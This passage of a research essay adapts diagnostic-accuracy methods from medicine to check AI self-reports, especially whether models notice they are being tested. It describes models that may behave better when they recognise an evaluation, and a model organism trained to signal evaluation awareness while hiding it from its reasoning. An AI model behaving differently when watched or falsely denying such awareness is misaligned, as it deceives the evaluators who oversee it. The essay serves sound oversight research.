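| Examples from the wrong state | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Wrong examples, correctly labeled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Wrong examples, falsely labeled as the named state | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The last two rows come from a separate format, in which the model first named the state the examples belonged to. In that format, unlabeled examples produced pulls of +0.012, +0.053 and +0.067. Correct labels brought the pull close to zero in all three models. Only Gemma showed the full pattern expected if reports follow the labels, because in the other two models the false label produced less pull than no label.

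The effects are small. An answer from a model actually steered toward the named state would score between −0.75 and −0.96, and the wrong examples moved the reports by 6 to 14% of that distance. The first row may matter more because, even without misleading examples, the reports overlapped only slightly more with the right answers than with the wrong ones, so the examples had little accuracy to reduce.

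The reporting model was also never in the state it described, so the test is closer to predicting behavior than to reporting a current mood. A model that was in the state might be less influenced by the examples.

Konrad's theoretical point doesn't depend on these numbers. Any pattern of reports that a researcher observes without changing the state could come from a mechanism that uses the state or from one that uses only the prompt. A high accuracy score under a single prompt can't distinguish the two, but a researcher can do so by changing the state while keeping the prompt fixed, and then changing the prompt while keeping the state fixed.

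### Mood ratings in system cards

Anthropic's system cards report how models rate their own circumstances, and these ratings have the weaknesses of any answer to a direct question. The June 2026 card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also compared self-rated sentiment with emotion probes. Martorell and Bianchi describe the correlations as moderate at most and note that Anthropic read the probes only after asking the question.

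A moderate correlation of this kind only weakly supports the ratings. In the small open models, ratings correlated modestly with probe readings taken after the question but hardly at all with readings taken before it. The question also affects both the rating and the later reading, so the two may agree partly because they share errors. The exact figures may not carry over to Claude, but the June comparison can't rule out the same problem.

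Mythos 5's probe readings also depended on who seemed to be asking. When a question opened with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team, the readings moved toward joy and tranquility and away from sadness and fear. The greeting might have changed the model's state, or the probes might just have responded to its friendly wording. Either way, readings taken in a welfare interview may not describe the model's state during ordinary tasks.

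Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's self-rated sentiment in interviews was among the highest of any model, while its emotional tone in training, deployment and audits was neutral to mildly positive. Pressure to give pleasant answers in interviews could explain the difference. But the interviews are about the model's circumstances and the other measures cover its work, so both results could be accurate.

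Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, rated its own sentiment similarly to other recent models. The ratings could be similar because the models are in similar states, or because they learned in training to describe themselves in the same warm terms.

Other published numbers depend on what the model has just read. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the welfare assessment, reports that the model put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%, but at between 15 and 35% when given internal documents. The drop may have been a sensible response to new evidence rather than a distortion, since the question concerns a disputed fact more than a passing state. That explanation would not apply to a mood rating that changed with the documents in the prompt, unless the documents changed the mood.

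## How to design a validation study

Developers want to know whether a model is right when it says it didn't notice that a task was a test, because a model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. The usual evidence, which is what the model says when asked afterward and what it mentions without being asked, can conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, and the earlier Opus 4.5 did so only 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Neither measure shows how often the models had noticed while they were working.

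The parts of the design proposed below come from diagnostic medicine and from published experiments on language models, but no published study appears to combine them all.

*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), a tool for judging studies of diagnostic tests, has reviewers describe the ideal trial before they assess a real one. Here the ideal trial would ask the model the question after each task in a large, ordinary sample and compare each answer with a fully reliable record of what the model had recognized. Nobody has such a record for an ordinary model, so the design consists largely of substitutes for it.

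### What the answer has to match

The target condition can't simply be that the task was a test. A model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test a model by trying to get around its safeguards. It also can't be that the model identifies the test when asked, because asking may prompt the model to consider the possibility.

A workable definition of suspecting a test is that the model represented the task as probably a test at some point between reading it and finishing its answer. That period ends before the auditor's question, so the question has to refer back to it: "Before this message, did you think the task might be a test?" Similarly, the question in the Phnom Penh study covered the two days that its urine strip could detect.

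The auditor also has to decide which kind of recognition counts. A model may notice that a question looks like an exam item, or suspect that someone is checking how it behaves. Donnelly and colleagues measure these separately, and results for one may not hold for the other.

### Measures that fail for different reasons

The probe and the behavioral measure should not share the self-report's weaknesses, so the probe's labels can't come from the model's statements about being tested.

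Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair set the same task, presented once as a real user's request and once as part of an evaluation. In six open models, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and what the models said unprompted about being evaluated stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it peaked lower than it did for random directions. This low correlation is weaker evidence of hidden awareness than it may seem, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness and all the prompts in this comparison came from the MASK benchmark, which left little variation to correlate.

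For the behavioral measure, the auditor can run each task repeatedly with and without the detail that reveals it is a test, such as an implausible company name, and compare the model's actions in the log. This measure misses any model that notices the test and acts the same anyway. Such cases may be common, since Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

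### Cases with a planted truth

The easiest way to create a known fact to check a self-report against is to tell the model that fact. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model organism, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that do this, then trained it to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning while still producing the sign.

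The sign's frequency depended strongly on the system prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of responses when the prompt didn't mention evaluation and 94.3% when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated. When the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the steering comparison. Telling the model that it was deployed had much less effect, and the sign still appeared in 98.3% of answers to MMLU exam questions. A deployed model can still be tested, so "you are deployed" is a poor planted negative.

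This organism is more useful for checking a probe than for checking self-reports, because it was trained not to mention evaluations. It also covers only some kinds of recognition. Across prompts, the sign was associated with the original model's remarks about exam-like questions (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not with its remarks about the intent behind a request (−0.09). On two sets of tool-use tasks, the sign appeared in only 0.4% and 6.3% of responses, even when the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation.

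The auditor should measure the accuracy of self-reports on the unmodified model, using clues that range from an announcement to a slightly odd detail. Nobody can be certain what the model recognized in the subtle cases, so the auditor can use latent class estimation there, starting from the error rates measured in the planted cases.

Medical researchers also create cases when natural ones are scarce. The protocol in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* allowed archived and laboratory-made specimens for infections too rare to supply enough positive samples.

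### Choices to fix in advance

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain. One is whether the researchers chose each cut-off beforehand or found it by exploring the data. Researchers who use a probe should report the same for its layer and tokens. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the probe fell below chance at several layers of some models, so a researcher who picked the layer after seeing the results could make the probe look more accurate than it is.

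Donnelly and colleagues' results illustrate how much the freedom to choose a readout can affect a comparison. They tested an activation oracle, a copy of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The best of its 18 readouts had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts, while the same readout from the model without this training had 0.362. With its own best readout, the model without this training reached 0.580, so most of the oracle's apparent advantage came from the choice of readout.

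The study also needs a simple text-only classifier as a baseline. One probe predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but only 0.477 on real conversations. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so the probe may have detected little beyond that word.

Cooney and colleagues adjusted their detectors on one pool of prompts and trivia questions and evaluated them on a separate pool, to avoid tuning on the test data. An auditor can do the same and publish the plan before running the second pool.

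### A single run

1. Give the model the task, let it finish, and save its activations.
2. Calculate the probe score from those activations, at the chosen layer and tokens.
3. Copy the conversation and ask the model whether it had thought, before this message, that the task might be a test. Allow "yes", "no" and "not sure".
4. In a second copy, ask whether an AI assistant given this task would have thought so.
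5. Repeat the task with and without the suspected clue and log the actions.
6. Score each measure without access to the others or to the planted status.

The probe reading comes first because the question itself can shift the activations, and the fourth step is the generic-subject control.

The last step guards against review bias, in which knowing one result influences how someone interprets another. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* (Kane, 2013) reviews studies of police officers trained to recognize drug use by questioning and examining suspects. In a 1985 laboratory study, the researchers told the officers which categories of drug to expect, which made a correct guess easier. A judge who reads the model's reasoning before deciding whether a vague answer counts as a denial has a similar advantage.

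### Three biases

**Spectrum bias** arises when a study includes mostly extreme cases. The officers in the laboratory study were less accurate when participants took lower doses, but the highlighted results were for doses three and six times the usual prescription. Binkowska and colleagues recruited people who had used cannabis at least monthly for two years and people who said they used no drugs, which left out most occasional users.

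In the extreme case, the prompt tells the model that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues' model organism often had to infer this from clues. When they evaluated a probe built with Heidari and colleagues' method on that organism, its median AUROC was 0.485, about chance. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a probe can separate test prompts from ordinary ones and still fail to predict which tests a model recognizes. Cooney and colleagues' detectors had a related weakness, performing much worse on lies the model was trained to tell than on lies it was prompted to tell.

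**Verification bias** arises when the result under study determines who gets checked. In two field studies that Kane reviews, laboratories rarely tested suspects' blood or urine unless the officer had concluded that drugs were present, so people the officers wrongly cleared were never counted. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out such unchecked cases makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The Khamene survey avoided this problem by correcting for the deniers it had not tested.

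Auditors are more likely to check only a model's denials than only its admissions, because an admission seems to settle the matter. Suppose a model noticed it was being tested in 100 of 1,000 tests. When asked, it admits to noticing 50 of them but also says yes after 45 tests it hadn't noticed. If the auditor checks only the denials and accepts every yes as true, the self-reports appear to have a sensitivity of 95/145, or 66%, and a specificity of 100%. The true values are 50% and 95%. If the auditor instead drops the unchecked admissions, the calculated sensitivity is zero because only denials remain.

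**Incorporation bias** occurs when the measure being tested helps determine the answer it is tested against. Kane's example is a study of whether a hand x-ray predicts surgery on a broken finger. The surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray and their decision will agree more than they should. The same happens if a judge labels a transcript "noticed" after reading the model's answer to the auditor's question. This bias also favored Cooney and colleagues' chain-of-thought judge.

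### How many transcripts

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a formula by Nancy Buderer. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance L on either side of the estimate,

transcripts needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / (L² × prevalence)

To estimate a sensitivity near 0.80 to within 0.05, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 transcripts in which the model noticed the test. If the model notices in 5% of transcripts, the auditor needs about 4,920 transcripts to find 246. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives 264 positive cases for an interval of the same width, so 246 is better treated as a minimum.

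The number of transcripts needed depends heavily on the assumptions. A sensitivity near 0.50, which is plausible for self-reports, requires 384 positive cases and about 7,680 transcripts. If the model detects only one test in a hundred, the original 246 positive cases require 24,600 transcripts. Specificity takes far fewer transcripts to estimate when most cases are negative. The 4,920 transcripts would estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within about 0.6 percentage points.

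Repeated responses to the same prompt are a poor substitute for new prompts. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model from only 1,000 prompts. Donnelly and colleagues found that how often the section sign appeared changed little when they sampled again, and they used one response per prompt. The 246 positive cases should therefore come from about as many different prompts.

The auditor can avoid most of the search for positive cases by creating 246 of them directly. The sensitivity measured this way applies to these created cases, and the auditor still has to measure prevalence separately.

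A validation study needs enough cases in each setting. The respiratory study planned for about 1,500 participants based on an average prevalence of 10%, which didn't guarantee enough positives for each infection. An auditor who combines exam questions, harmful requests and tool-use tasks would face the same problem. Donnelly and colleagues' best detector was a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make the model likely to produce. Its AUROC was 0.821 on real conversations (95% interval 0.790 to 0.851) but 0.516 on one set of test prompts (0.454 to 0.578), where it may have performed no better than chance.

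For each setting, the auditor should publish all four counts, the unsure answers and the intervals, because a single percentage can be uninformative. One of the police studies reported that when officers said drugs were present, they were right 94% of the time. Kane points out that the officers had said so about all 173 suspects, of whom 162 had drugs in their blood. Saying "drugs" at random would have been right about as often.

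### Reading the four combinations

Suppose the model noticed the test in 246 of the 4,920 transcripts. As in the earlier invented example, the self-report has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95, and the probe has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If their errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

| Model's answer | Probe | Transcripts | Share in which the model had noticed |
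|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | 122 | 81% |
| Yes | Negative | 235 | 10% |
| No | Positive | 542 | 18% |
| No | Negative | 4,021 | 0.6% |

When the self-report and the probe are both positive, the auditor can reasonably assume the model noticed, and should be wary of treating its behavior in that run as typical. When both are negative, the denial is probably true, at least for the kinds of recognition the probe can detect. An admission with a negative probe is most likely false at these rates, so the auditor should check how often the model answers yes in planted negatives before believing the admission.

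When the model denies noticing a test but the probe is positive, the denial is true in 82% of cases here and false in 18%, even though this combination is the most likely to lead to an accusation. The model seldom notices tests, so the probe's false alarms outnumber the false denials. If the model noticed 40% of tests, about 74% of these denials would be false. With a weaker probe that had the same specificity and an AUROC of 0.717, the median for Donnelly and colleagues' best detector, the 18% would drop to roughly 8%, assuming normally distributed scores.

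In drug testing, rapid urine screens use antibodies, which can also bind to substances that resemble the drug. Laboratories therefore routinely follow up a positive result with a method that separates and identifies the molecules, as in the Rafsanjan study. Repeating the rapid screen would be much less useful, because whatever caused a false positive the first time would probably cause another. For the same reason, a second probe trained on the same examples can't confirm the first.

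The behavioral comparison is a better second test. If it has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, a positive result raises the chance that the model had noticed from 18% to 61%. With a specificity of 0.99, the chance would rise to 94%. When choosing a confirmatory test, an auditor should therefore prioritize avoiding false alarms, even if the test misses some cases. If the model denies noticing but the probe is positive, the auditor should record the verdict as "unresolved" until the confirmatory test is also positive.

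Even a confirmed marker result that contradicts a model's denial doesn't show that the model lied. In Binkowska and colleagues' study, 16 of the 75 participants had a drug in their hair that they hadn't reported. Some may have concealed their use, but sellers often mix ecstasy and heroin with other drugs, so a person can take a drug unknowingly. Similarly, a model's activations may represent that it is being tested without that information affecting its answer. Researchers need further evidence to call the denial concealment, such as the model correctly reporting the same kind of recognition when nothing discourages it.

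The auditor should also not run the second test only on disagreements and then use the results to rescore the self-reports. This is discrepant analysis, which Subtil and colleagues link to incorporation bias. The auditor can avoid it by also retesting a random sample of the agreements, such as 200 of the 4,021 double negatives, and weighting the results to represent the rest.

### What published studies leave out

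Researchers already take many of these steps separately. Donnelly and colleagues have a label for each response, read the activations before the sign appears, and report intervals for each set of prompts. Heidari and colleagues also take readings before the model responds, and compare their probe with random directions. Cooney and colleagues ask control questions about traits a model doesn't have, such as whether a model that hides a belief about the user's gender also knows the user's age. Blandfort and Pawar fix their main claims in advance and include the generic-subject question.

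The largest gap is in testing self-reports themselves. Donnelly and colleagues test whether detectors predict the section sign, and Heidari and colleagues compare a probe with spontaneous remarks, so neither study measures how often a direct denial is true. Researchers studying models also seldom choose a sample size based on the precision they want, or follow up disagreements with a different kind of test.

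Medical researchers have often neglected these steps too. In a survey cited by Malhotra and Indrayan, only one of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies in leading ophthalmology journals reported calculating its sample size beforehand. Santos and colleagues judged that most studies in their review of substance use measures had a high risk of bias. Reporting guidelines have helped a little. Bossuyt and colleagues note that after the first STARD list appeared in 2003, reports included an average of 1.4 more of its items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) provides a version for medical tests that rely on AI, but auditors would have to adapt it to studies in which the model answers the questions.
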